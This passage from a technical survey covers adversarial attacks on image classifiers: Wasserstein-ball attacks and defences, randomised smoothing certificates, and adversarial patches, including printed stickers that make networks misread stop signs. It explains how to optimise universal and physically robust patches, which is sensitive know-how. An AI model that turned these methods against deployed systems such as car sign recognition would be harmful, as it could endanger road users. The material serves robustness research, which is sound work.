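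Computing constraints also limit how far mass can move. A full transport plan for a 224-by-224 colour photograph has more than 22 billion entries, so Wong and colleagues, and later Wu and colleagues, let mass move only to the 25 pixels in the 5-by-5 square around its starting point. As Hu and colleagues note, no such plan can shift the image by more than two pixels, whatever the Wasserstein radius. A 10% shift on CIFAR-10 is 3.2 pixels, so these plans cannot produce it.

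Simply raising the radius is not an attractive remedy, because a ball large enough for a one-pixel shift also admits the stripes, and far worse in a real picture. Hu and colleagues suggest limiting how much the displacements vary across the plan as well. In symbols, with the total mass set to 1 and each position written as a pair of coordinates, they would cap

Σ Πᵢⱼ |j − i|² − | Σ Πᵢⱼ (j − i) |²

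This is the variance of the displacement. It is zero for the plan that moves the whole white bar by one pixel. For the stripes, the best plan moves the three units by 0, 1 and 2 pixels, and the variance is 0.67. The cap would therefore separate two changes that have the same Wasserstein distance. Similarly, stAdv's smoothness penalty is zero for a uniform shift. Hu and colleagues left the idea untested because the condition is not convex and so does not fit easily into the existing algorithms.

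### Moving images instead of pixels

"Wasserstein robustness" has a second meaning in machine learning. In distributionally robust optimisation, the ball surrounds the whole data distribution rather than a single image. The mass is probability, so each image in a test set of 10,000 has a mass of one ten-thousandth. A transport plan moves this probability from original images to altered ones, and the defender wants the classifier to do well on every distribution within a certain distance of the data distribution.

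The cost of a move is the distance between two whole images. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) and *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) both use the ℓ∞ distance in their experiments and assign an infinite cost to changing a label.

The order p of the distance determines how the attacker may divide the budget among images. At order ∞, no image may move further than ε, so each must stay within the ordinary norm ball around the original. At order 1, only the average change has to stay within ε. With 100 images and a budget of 8/255, the attacker could leave 90 of them unchanged and change the other ten by 80/255 each. Order 2 limits the root-mean-square change, which is stricter than order 1 and looser than order ∞. At any finite order, the attacker can use less of the budget on images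 that the classifier already gets wrong or that need only a tiny change, leaving more for the rest.

This freedom makes attacks much more damaging. Le and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that labels 84.6% of unaltered images correctly. With ε = 8/255 throughout, their most damaging attacks reduced its accuracy to 55.5% at order ∞, 25.2% at order 2 and 12.9% at order 1. Bai and colleagues started from a network with 57.0% accuracy under a per-image attack and 43.0% under an attack of order 2. Brief extra training against the order-2 attack raised these to 60.0% and 50.5%. Across five networks, accuracy under the order-2 attack rose by 1 to 10 percentage points, but the three networks originally trained on additional data lost 1 to 3 points under the per-image attack.

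None of these figures measures how well a classifier resists the transport of pixel mass. Both studies use ℓ∞ distance, under which shifting a white bar on a black background by one pixel gives a distance of 1, the largest possible between two images.

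## Attacks and defences inside the Wasserstein ball

PGD alternates a step that raises the loss with a projection back to the nearest point of the perturbation set. In an ℓ∞ ball, the projection just clips each pixel separately. In a Wasserstein ball, no pixel has a limit of its own, because any mass it gains has to come from other pixels, and the cost depends on how far it travels. To project an image w onto the ball around x, the attacker has to find the closest image z that a sufficiently cheap transport plan can reach:

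minimise ½‖w − z‖² over z and Π, where Π ≥ 0, row i of Π sums to xᵢ, column j sums to zⱼ, and Σᵢⱼ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ ≤ ε

Both x and w have a total mass of 1 here. The attacker only needs the image z, but must also solve for all n² entries of the plan Π. PGD repeats the projection up to several hundred times per image. General-purpose solvers are far too slow for this.

### Projected Sinkhorn

In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong and colleagues solve a slightly different problem that is much cheaper. They weight the squared distance by a constant λ and add an entropy term:

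minimise (λ/2)‖w − z‖² + Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ, under the same conditions

The entropy term is smallest when the plan spreads mass evenly over many destinations, so it favours spread-out plans. The larger λ is, the less this matters. In return, the solution has a simple form. Attach a multiplier αᵢ to each row condition, βⱼ to each column condition and ψ ≥ 0 to the budget, then set the derivatives to zero:

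Πᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ) · exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) · exp(βⱼ)

zⱼ = wⱼ − βⱼ/λ

For a digit, 1,569 of these multipliers, or dual variables, determine all 614,656 plan entries. The variable ψ penalises moving mass over longer distances. With ψ = 2 and everything else equal, the plan sends 14% as much mass to a pixel one step away as it leaves in place, and 2% as much to a pixel two steps away.

The algorithm updates the dual variables in turn until they settle:

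1. Choose α so that each row sums to xᵢ. This has a direct solution, αᵢ = log xᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(βⱼ − ψCᵢⱼ − 1).
2. Choose β so that each column sums to wⱼ − βⱼ/λ. Here βⱼ appears both inside and outside an exponential, so the solution uses the Lambert W function, the inverse of x·eˣ.
3. Compare the cost of the current plan with ε and take a Newton step on ψ, which raises the price if the plan is too expensive and lowers it if there is budget left over. Keep ψ at zero or above.

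The first two updates closely resemble the Sinkhorn iteration, an established method for rescaling a table's rows and columns to given totals. Projected Sinkhorn is named after this iteration. Limiting transport to a 5-by-5 square keeps each round short. On CIFAR-10, projecting a batch of 100 images takes 30 to 40 rounds of about 0.02 seconds each. On MNIST, a 3-by-3 square weakened the attack, while a 7-by-7 square made little difference.

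The attack repeatedly changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, and projects the result back onto the Wasserstein ball. The ball's radius starts small and grows until the label changes. A standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.7% accuracy on unaltered images misclassified 25% of images at radius 0.01, and its accuracy fell to 3% at radius 0.1. Adversarial training with a shorter version of the attack raised accuracy at radius 0.1 to 76%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 80.7%. The radius also grew during training, to avoid a sudden loss of robustness just beyond a single training radius.

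### What the entropy term does to the attack

Apart from the problem of pixels brighter than white, projected Sinkhorn returns an image inside the ball, but not necessarily the nearest one. Wu and colleagues tested it on two random 20-by-20 images at a Wasserstein distance of 0.797. Projecting the second image onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the first should give an image at distance 0.5. Projected Sinkhorn returned one at 0.27 with a strong entropy term, and at 0.44 with the weakest one that caused no numerical errors. With a ball of radius 1, the second image was already inside, so an exact projection would have left it unchanged, but projected Sinkhorn moved it to a distance between 0.36 and 0.56.

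The white bar (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) shows how this can happen. Suppose the entropy term moves 0.1 units of mass from each white pixel to each of its neighbours. The result is (1, 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0). The plan moves 0.5 units by one pixel, so its transport cost is 0.5. But the transfers between white pixels, which account for 0.4 of that cost, cancel out, so the new image is at a distance of only 0.1 from the original.

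In PGD, this happens at every step. A small step moves the image slightly away from the original, and the loose projection then pulls it back towards the centre of the ball. Wu and colleagues found that with small steps the attack stayed near the centre and barely lowered accuracy. Large steps work better, probably because the squared distance outweighs the entropy term when w is far from x, but they make the search erratic. Weakening the entropy term also strengthens the attack, until the exponentials overflow.

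The entropy term in Wong and colleagues' algorithm also explains why the changes in their adversarial examples traced the shapes of the objects in the picture, which they attributed to the Wasserstein distance. The term makes every pixel share mass with its neighbours. These exchanges cancel wherever brightness is uniform, so only the edges change, as bright pixels lose mass to dark ones. When Wu and colleagues used attacks with a weak entropy term or none, the changes were sparse and did not follow outlines. The outlines returned when they made the term 10,000 times stronger in one of these attacks.

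### Larger steps in a different direction

Hu and colleagues kept the Sinkhorn approach but took a much larger step before the projection, so that one pixel could gain or lose up to 6% of the image's total mass. They also followed the gradient itself instead of its sign, so the pixels that most affect the loss change the most. A sign step changes pixels by the same amount however little they affect the loss, which is probably especially wasteful when every transfer uses up budget.

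The table gives the percentage accuracy of the networks that Wong and colleagues adversarially trained. Hu and colleagues multiply each radius by the number of pixels, so 100 means a radius of about 0.13 for a 784-pixel digit.

| Attack | MNIST, 100 | MNIST, 200 | CIFAR-10, 100 | CIFAR-10, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94 | 91 | 82 | 81 |
| Larger steps | 88 | 69 | 55 | 23 |
| Larger steps along the gradient | 39 | 8 | 20 | 9 |

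On MNIST, most of the drop came from the change of direction, while on CIFAR-10 both changes mattered. The MNIST figures may be slightly too high. They start at 100% for the smallest radii, but Wu and colleagues measured 97.3% on unaltered digits for what appears to be the same network.

Hu and colleagues developed constrained Sinkhorn to keep clipping from putting these stronger attacks over budget. It adds the condition that no pixel may exceed white. Each pixel gets another dual variable, which stays at zero unless the pixel would otherwise exceed that limit. This increased the time needed to attack the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes, but starting each projection from the previous one's dual variables cut the time to 38 minutes. With the new steps as well, the average radius needed to fool a standard MNIST network fell from 0.443 to 0.135, with no further increase in time.

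### Searching over transport plans

Wu and colleagues search for a transport plan instead of an image. Any plan whose rows sum to the original pixel values also determines the new image, because the new value of pixel j is the sum of column j. The attacker can therefore solve

maximise L(θ, column sums of Π, y) over Π, where Π ≥ 0, row i sums to xᵢ, and Σᵢⱼ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ ≤ ε · (total mass of x)

The columns no longer have to match a separate unknown image. Only the transport budget still links the rows, and a single multiplier ψ can enforce it.

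Their first method, dual projection, runs PGD on the plan. After a gradient step, the plan usually has the wrong row totals and exceeds the Wasserstein limit. For a given multiplier ψ, the algorithm subtracts ψCᵢⱼ from each entry, then replaces each row with the nearest non-negative row that has the right total. If the new plan still exceeds the limit, ψ has to rise; otherwise it can fall. Halving the range of possible values of ψ about 15 times determines it to roughly four decimal places.

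For example, suppose a pixel has mass 1, any part of which can stay in place or move one pixel to the right, and the transport budget is 0.4. After the gradient step, 0.5 stays and 0.9 moves, which exceeds the pixel's mass by 0.4. With a Lagrange multiplier of zero, the projection subtracts 0.2 from each amount and gives (0.3, 0.7), whose transport cost of 0.7 is over budget. With a multiplier of 0.6, the amounts before projection become (0.5, 0.3), and the projection adds 0.1 to each to give (0.6, 0.4), which exactly meets the budget.

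The second method uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which needs no projection. In round t, it approximates the loss by a linear function, finds the permitted plan that maximises this function, and moves the current plan 2/(t + 1) of the way towards it, a fraction that shrinks each round. A mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted, so the search never leaves the permitted set.

A penalty on moving mass does not reliably solve the linear problem by itself. Suppose a pixel has one unit of mass and the budget allows only half of it to move. At the correct penalty, staying and moving are equally good, so the penalty does not determine how to split the mass, and a rounding error can cause the whole unit to move, using twice the budget. Wu and colleagues add a weak entropy term to make the split unique.

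The table gives the percentage accuracy of standard networks under these attacks, with the radius after each dataset's name.

| Attack | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 0.001 | CIFAR-10, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, original settings | 96.5 | 78.0 | 93.0 | 85.7 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, weaker entropy term | 95.2 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 65.6 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 67.5 | 2.2 | 33.5 | 3.7 |
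| Dual projection | 63.4 | 1.4 | 30.3 | 3.4 |

At radius 0.005 on CIFAR-10, dual projection does about as much damage as Wong and colleagues had reported at radius 0.1, which is 20 times larger. On 100 ImageNet photographs, dual projection at radius 0.005 cut a network's accuracy from 72% to 7%, while the best-tuned projected Sinkhorn cut it to about 38%.

If anything, the comparison is biased towards the older attack, projected Sinkhorn. Wu and colleagues corrected their own altered images so that no pixel exceeded white, which weakened their attacks, but they had no efficient way to do the same for projected Sinkhorn. Without the correction, dual projection reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.2% at radius 0.005. The new methods are also faster. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, each round of dual projection took between a fifth and a seventh of the time of a Sinkhorn round, and Frank-Wolfe was two to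 three times faster than dual projection.

### Retraining with the stronger attacks

Wu and colleagues used Frank-Wolfe for adversarial training, with a fixed radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR-10. The table compares percentage accuracy under dual projection.

| Training | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, 0.001 | CIFAR-10, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
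| Standard | 98.9 | 63.4 | 0.0 | 94.8 | 30.3 | 3.4 |
| Against projected Sinkhorn | 97.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 81.7 | 72.5 | 42.2 |
| Against Frank-Wolfe | 95.8 | 92.6 | 59.7 | 82.6 | 76.8 | 56.8 |

On MNIST, training against the weak attack was worse than no defence. At radius 0.1, the network trained against projected Sinkhorn kept 95.0% accuracy under that attack but only 1.1% under dual projection, whereas the standard network kept 63.4%. Wu and colleagues think the trained network overfitted to the attack used in training. On CIFAR-10, the older training helped, but the new training helped more without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. At radius 0.005, the new network kept 56.8% accuracy and the old one 41.2%, each under the attack, of the three, that damaged it most.

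The new training also has limits. On MNIST, it collapsed at radii of 0.4 and 0.5, and the CIFAR-10 radius of 0.005 is very small.

Hu and colleagues also retrained networks with their own attack. Retraining raised accuracy under that attack, at their radius of 100, from 39% to 81% on MNIST and from 20% to 52% on CIFAR-10. These gains are probably overstated, because stronger attacks exist. Their attack left the older MNIST network with 39% accuracy at a radius of about 0.13, while dual projection reduced what appears to be the same network to 1.1% at a smaller radius of 0.1.

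Their CIFAR-10 results contain another warning sign. The retrained network's accuracy fell to 43% at a budget of 200 and stayed there up to 1,600, whereas the MNIST network's fell to 1% over the same range. A network is unlikely to withstand an eightfold increase in budget without losing any accuracy, so the attack was probably failing to use the larger budget.

Wu and colleagues found a clearer case of a failing search. Under the Frank-Wolfe attack, the accuracy of the older MNIST network rose from 4.8% at radius 0.1 to 39.6% at radius 0.5. True robustness cannot increase with the radius, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. They attribute the rise to the final correction of overbright pixels, since without it accuracy fell steadily as the radius grew.

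### Why interval bounds fail

A proof of robustness is especially valuable after one attack has overturned the results of another, but interval bound propagation cannot provide one here. In a uniformly grey 32-by-32 image, a radius of 0.001 is enough to turn one pixel black and its neighbour white. The attacker can choose any pair of neighbours, so every pixel has an interval from 0 to 1. The radius allows only one such move, but the box built from these intervals contains every possible grey-scale image.

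Wong and colleagues identified this obstacle themselves. Some verifiers can handle the Wasserstein ball at the input, because they only need the maximum of a linear function over it, which a simplified version of projected Sinkhorn can compute. However, these verifiers also rely on interval bounds on the values of the network's ReLU units, and those bounds become useless for the same reason. Wong and colleagues concluded that proofs would need fundamentally new techniques.

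### Adding noise to the flows between pixels

*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) applies randomised smoothing by describing changes to an image as net flows across the boundaries between neighbouring pixels. A transport plan would instead record where all the mass starts and ends. In a single row, such as the white bar, the flows add up to the transport cost.

The same works in two dimensions if distance means horizontal plus vertical steps. Ling and Okada proved in 2007 that the cheapest set of flows then costs the same as the cheapest transport plan:

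W(x, x′) = min ‖δ‖₁ over all flows δ that turn x into x′

Here ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the flows. A 28-by-28 image has only 1,512 boundaries, and successive flows add up. An attack with transport cost ρ is therefore equivalent to adding a set of flows whose ℓ1 norm is ρ, and randomised smoothing already had certificates for ℓ1 changes.

The defender adds random noise to the flow across every boundary, classifies the resulting image, and takes a vote over 10,000 noisy copies. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. If its standard deviation is σ, shifting its centre by an ℓ1 length of ρ changes the probability density at any point by at most a factor of exp(√2ρ/σ), so no label's probability can change by more than that factor either. If the top label has probability p, it therefore keeps its majority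 as long as

p · exp(−√2ρ/σ) ≥ (1 − p) · exp(√2ρ/σ)

Solving for ρ gives σ/(2√2) · ln(p/(1−p)). The attacks measure distance in a straight line, which can be shorter than the sum of horizontal and vertical steps by a factor of up to √2, so the certified radius is

R = (σ/4) · ln( p / (1 − p) )

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, R is 0.0115. As in other forms of smoothing, the guarantee is statistical, and here it holds with 95% confidence.

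A simpler alternative is to add Laplace noise directly to the pixels and convert the ordinary ℓ1 certificate into a Wasserstein one. This works because moving a unit of mass changes two pixels by one unit each, so the sum of the absolute pixel changes is at most twice the Wasserstein distance. Levine and Feizi compared the two methods on MNIST. The median radius is the largest radius at which at least half of the test images are certified as correctly classified.

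| σ | Flow noise, accuracy | Flow noise, median radius | Pixel noise, accuracy | Pixel noise, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 | 98.9% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 | 97.4% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 | 91.1% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.2% | 0 | 61.4% | 0 |

For the same p, the formulas differ only by a factor of √2, but images are also easier to classify under flow noise than under pixel noise. If the classifier relies on the total brightness of a 10-by-10 patch, for example, independent noise on the 100 pixels adds a variance of 100σ² to that total. Flows inside the patch only move mass between its pixels, so the total changes only through flows across the 40 pixel boundaries around its edge, which add a variance of 40σ².

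These radii are very small. A typical MNIST digit has about as much mass as 100 white pixels, so a radius of 0.0132 allows an attacker to move about 1.3 white pixels' worth of mass by one pixel. On CIFAR-10, the best median radius was 0.000223, from a smoothed classifier with 77.6% accuracy. A mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a total mass of 1,536, so the attacker could move only about 0.34 units of mass by one pixel, which is about a third of the range of a single colour value.

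More noise helps only up to a point, because it increases σ in the formula but lowers p. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies received the same label, the defender could conclude with 95% confidence only that p is at least 0.9997. With σ = 0.01, this bound gives a maximum radius of about 0.02.

Levine and Feizi found that their smoothed MNIST classifier typically withstood attacks at radii about 100 times larger than those they could certify. But they attacked it with projected Sinkhorn, and much of this gap may exist because that attack is weak. On CIFAR-10, dual projection fools a standard network on most images at radius 0.001, less than five times the median radius certified for the smoothed network. But these are different networks, and neither Hu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested their attacks on a smoothed one.

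Better ℓ1 certificates might increase the certified radii. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 that exceeds that of earlier methods by more than 30% at ℓ1 radii of 1.5 and above. Its certificates cover changes to pixels, but the mathematics should also apply to flows.

### Later attacks and certificates

Few later papers attack or certify image classifiers under this threat model. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) still cites Levine and Feizi's method as the smoothing certificate for Wasserstein distance.

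Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, use the same flows to obtain proofs without random sampling. They write every grey-scale image as a fixed reference image r plus the effect of some flows, x = r + Aδ, where the matrix A adds each flow to one pixel and subtracts it from its neighbour. If the network's first layer computes Wx + b, then in terms of the flows it computes

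(WA)δ + (Wr + b)

This is an ordinary first layer with different weights, so any existing verifier for ℓ1 balls can handle the network.

This can avoid the problem with interval bounds because each entry of the new weights WA is the difference between a neuron's weights at two neighbouring pixels. If neighbouring weights never differ by more than 0.2, and the attacker can move one unit of mass by one pixel, the neuron's input changes by at most 0.2. The bounds on the neurons therefore stay useful, even though an individual pixel can still turn fully black or white.

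Many sets of flows produce images with negative pixel values, which an attacker could never use. Wegel and colleagues offer a second version that excludes these flows. It takes more computation but can certify a larger radius. With a complete verifier, one that always finds a proof if the image is safe, this version gives the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. They also run PGD directly on the flows and report that this takes much less computation than earlier Wasserstein attacks.

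Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, apply the threat model to electrocardiograms. For one-dimensional signals, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two signals' running totals, so computing it requires no search for a transport plan. Their attack clips the altered signal to an ℓ∞ ball, then reduces its Wasserstein distance by gradient descent until it is within budget. Against a convolutional network, the success rate reached 100% on one dataset of heartbeats, but on two others it eventually fell as the ℓ∞ limit grew. Since a looser limit only gives the attacker more options, the search was again failing to find adversarial examples that existed. Wang and colleagues also tested Wasserstein smoothing as a defence and found that it recovered some accuracy but had limitations in many cases.

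Other recent papers study the Wasserstein ball around a whole data distribution, where projection can be far easier. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai and colleagues, 2023), the attack pairs each image with its own altered version and scales all the changes by the same factor. If the changes are twice the budget, for example, it halves them all.

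## Patches that change a small area without limit

The patch threat model limits only the area that an attacker may change. The change need not be imperceptible, and most patches are busy, colourful squares that anyone can see.

### The set of patched images

A mask m is a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the image, with ones where the patch goes. If p holds the patch's pixel values, the altered image is

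x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Pixels outside the mask keep their values, and pixels inside it take theirs from p, which can be anything between 0 and 1. The perturbation set S(x) contains every image the attacker can make with any p and any permitted mask. The permitted masks are usually all the squares of a given size that fit in the frame.

A 32-by-32 patch covers 1,024 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, or about 2%. Its left edge can lie in any of 193 columns (224 − 32 + 1) and its top edge in any of 193 rows, so it has 193² = 37,249 possible positions. A computer can try every position but not every possible patch, because at each position the attacker chooses 3,072 colour values, as many as in a whole CIFAR-10 image.

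Patched images usually lie far outside the commonly used ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls. Turning a black 32-by-32 square white in a grey-scale image gives an ℓ2 distance of √1024 = 32 and an ℓ∞ distance of 1. An ℓ0 ball that allows 1,024 changed pixels contains every patched image, but it also contains images whose changed pixels are scattered, and the number of ways to choose those pixels has more than 2,000 digits. If the changes were spread evenly, there would be one in every 7-by-7 block of the image. A patch leaves every pixel outside its square unchanged, and provable defences rely on this.

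Even a patch of limited area can change the correct label of an image, by hiding a small object or by containing a recognisable picture of something else. Researchers deal with this by keeping the patch away from the main object, or by comparing it with a harmless patch of the same size.

### A patch for one image

The easiest patch to make is an image-specific one, which the attacker fits to one picture at one position. PGD needs little adjustment to do this. The gradient steps change only the pixels inside the mask, and the projection clips those pixels to between 0 and 1. The attacker can aim for a particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted attack).

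*LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) puts a 42-by-42 patch, which covers 2% of the pixels, near a corner of a 299-by-299 ImageNet photograph, where it is unlikely to hide the main object. Each step of the attack raises the score of the target class and lowers the score of the class that currently scores highest. In about 100 trials with random images and targets, an Inception-v3 network misclassified 98% of the patched images and assigned 91% to the target class. The patches' pixel values could go below 0 or above 1, which no image file can store, so the patches fall outside S(x) and a real attacker would probably succeed less often.

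*Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) kept pixel values valid but used a larger patch, a 64-by-64-pixel square in the top left corner that covered 8% of the image. The paper attacked a VGG19 network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with a random target label for each, and the network assigned the target label to 99.98% of them.

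Patches like these are fragile. When Karmon and colleagues moved one of theirs by one pixel, the network again predicted the original label with high confidence. The patch also failed in another photograph unless they copied a border of the original scene with it.

### Expectation over transformation

Nobody can place a sticker with one-pixel precision, and a camera will see it from a different angle each time. Rotations and shifts, which give the attacker extra options in a purely spatial attack, are obstacles here. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with them by averaging over them during the search. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for an image x′ that maximises

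average over t from T of [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here y* is the target label, and t is a random transformation drawn from a distribution T that the attacker chooses, such as a rotation combined with a change of brightness and some noise. The distance d, weighted by λ, keeps the altered image close to the original. The attacker can't compute the average exactly, so at each step they draw a few transformations, compute the gradient through each and follow the mean. Changes that help at only one angle tend to cancel out, so the perturbation builds up from changes that help at most angles.

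An attacker using EOT optimizes for average success across views and can accept failure in a few of them, whereas a defender who trains on the worst of ten rotations needs the network to classify even the worst case correctly.

Athalye and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 flat images, each under 1,000 random transformations, and the network gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. They then treated the rendering of a three-dimensional object as the transformation and searched for a pattern to put on its surface. This works because, for a fixed pose, each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of pixels in the surface pattern, so the gradient is easy to compute. Across 200 combinations of object and target, the network gave the target label 83.4% of the time on average.

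Finally, they 3D-printed two of the objects, adding camera noise, lighting and printing errors to the transformations, and took 100 photographs of each. The network labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of the photographs and "turtle" in 2%. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59% and correctly in 10%. These attacks were not yet patches, because they slightly recoloured the whole surface of an object.

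### One patch for any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, removed the distance term and averaged over the scene as well. Write A(p, x, l, t) for the image made by applying a transformation t (a rotation and a change of scale) to the patch p and pasting the result into image x at location l. The attacker looks for the patch that maximises

average over images x, locations l and transformations t of log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t))

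A patch trained this way is targeted, and it is also universal because the attacker makes it once, without knowing which picture it will end up in. The attacker can publish the patch, and others can print it without understanding how it works.

Brown and colleagues used "toaster" as the target and five ImageNet networks: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They compared four kinds of patch:

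- a patch trained on a single network and tested on the same one;
- a patch trained on all five networks together, with the success rate averaged over them;
- a patch trained on four networks and tested on the fifth, which makes it a black-box attack;
- a photograph of a real toaster, as a control.

For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random locations into 400 randomly chosen test images. Larger patches succeeded more often. According to Karmon and colleagues' summary of the results, a white-box patch had to cover about 10% of the image to work about 90% of the time. A patch disguised as an ordinary design had to be larger.

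Brown and colleagues also printed the patch they had trained on all five networks. VGG16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch on the table, the classification changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. This was a white-box test, since VGG16 was one of the training networks. On a third-party phone app, the printed patch had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They had not optimised its colours for printing, which may partly explain this limitation.

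Karmon and colleagues also made universal patches, for 14 target classes, and tested them in the bottom right corner of 100 new images. With valid pixel values, the target class was the top prediction in 74.1% of attempts. The patches covered only 2% of the image, much less than Brown and colleagues needed, but the task was easier because each patch had to work on only one network and did not have to work when rotated or scaled. Success varied greatly by target. "Baseball" succeeded on nearly every kind of image and "volcano" on few, perhaps because a small square can hold the texture of a baseball but not the overall shape of a volcano.

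### Salience as an explanation

According to Brown and colleagues, the effect arises because a photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so a network has to learn which item is the most salient, or prominent. They suggest that a patch can be far more salient to the network than any real object.

The toaster photograph tests whether the patches worked only by adding a small toaster to the scene, which would make "toaster" a defensible answer. If so, a photograph of a real toaster should work about as well, but it did much worse at the same sizes. This does not establish that the patches worked through salience instead, since almost any patch optimised to raise the toaster score would probably beat an unoptimised photograph.

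For more direct evidence, Karmon and colleagues took patched images, adjusted all the pixels by gradient steps until the network returned to the correct label, and recorded where the changes fell. If the patch had captured all of the network's response, most of the change should have been inside it. In some images, at least as much of the change fell outside the patch as inside, and in others, including those with an "iPod" or "tree frog" patch, most of it fell outside.

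Subramanya and colleagues got the opposite result with Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to a label. Their ordinary targeted patches covered 8% of the image and received 76% of the heat. They then changed the attacker's objective to also penalize heat inside the patch. The new patches received only 6.8% of the heat, less than their share of the area, and the network still gave the target label to 78% of the images. Since nothing outside the patch had changed, the patch must have caused these errors, but the heatmap did not show this. This result undermines heatmaps as evidence for salience, and presumably gradient maps as evidence against it. The salience explanation remains plausible, but such maps alone cannot confirm it.

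### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used black and white stickers to make networks misread a real stop sign. Their objective resembles EOT with a mask. They look for the change δ that minimises

λ‖m ⊙ δ‖ + NPS + average over photographs xᵢ of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(m ⊙ δ)), y* )

J is the loss for the target label y*, so it is low when the network f gives that label. Tᵢ turns and scales the stickers to match the sign in photograph i. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the design, it multiplies the distances to all printable colours, which gives zero if the colour is printable. The first term discourages large changes, although the patch threat model allows changes of any size within the patch.

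Eykholt and colleagues used both real photographs, taken from different distances and angles, and digitally transformed ones, because they thought simulation alone might miss physical effects. To position the stickers, they first ran the search over the whole sign with an ℓ1 penalty, which concentrates the change in a few places, and then confined the mask to those places. They shaped the result to resemble graffiti.

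They tested two small networks they had trained themselves. The first read the stickered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 combinations of distance and angle, and in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled from a car driving towards the sign at no more than 20 mph. The second read it as a speed limit of 80 in 12 of the 15 positions and 87.5% of the frames.

In all these tests, Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they cropped semi-randomly instead, the share of images with the target label fell to 70% for the first network and 60% for the second, although at least 90% still got some wrong label. A car must find the sign itself with an object detector, which searches the whole scene and draws a box around each object it finds. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a reply by Lu and colleagues, who found that the stickers on the signs did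 not fool the leading detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version did.

### What printing and photographing cost the attacker

Printed patches usually work less well than digital ones. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches lowered object detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, but the same patches lowered it only to 0.90 when printed. Printing changed the colour of 99.34% of the patch's pixels, and pixel values also fluctuated from moment to moment under controlled conditions.

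Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, stuck printed patches on four shop products and photographed them from five angles and four distances. Compared with photographs without a patch, image recognition accuracy fell from 100% to 56% on Taobao and from 95% to 55% on JD, two Chinese shopping platforms. Liu and colleagues do not report either system's accuracy with a plain sticker of the same size, so part of the drop may not be due to the patches' design.

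These attacks were also much weaker than the best digital one. Most of the difference could come from the attackers' lack of access to the model rather than from printing. In the digital tests, a patch covering 0.4% of the image reduced accuracy to 5.4% on the network it was trained on, but only to 22%, 32% and 74% on three other networks. The results on the two platforms fall within that range.

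Physical tests of patches vary too much for close comparison. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that these tests often present isolated successes, without controlling the lighting, the target's pose or the position of the patch. Training with EOT also doesn't establish how well a finished patch works. *AdvScene* (2026) therefore proposes keeping one patch fixed and systematically varying the viewing conditions inside a digital reconstruction of a real place.

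### Sign recognition in commercial cars

In the most thorough test on deployed systems, most attacks failed. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars of model year 2023 or 2024 from some of the best-selling brands in the United States. They rebuilt three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, including that of Eykholt and colleagues, because none had public code. They trained the patches on two public detectors and drove the cars past patched stop signs and speed limit signs.

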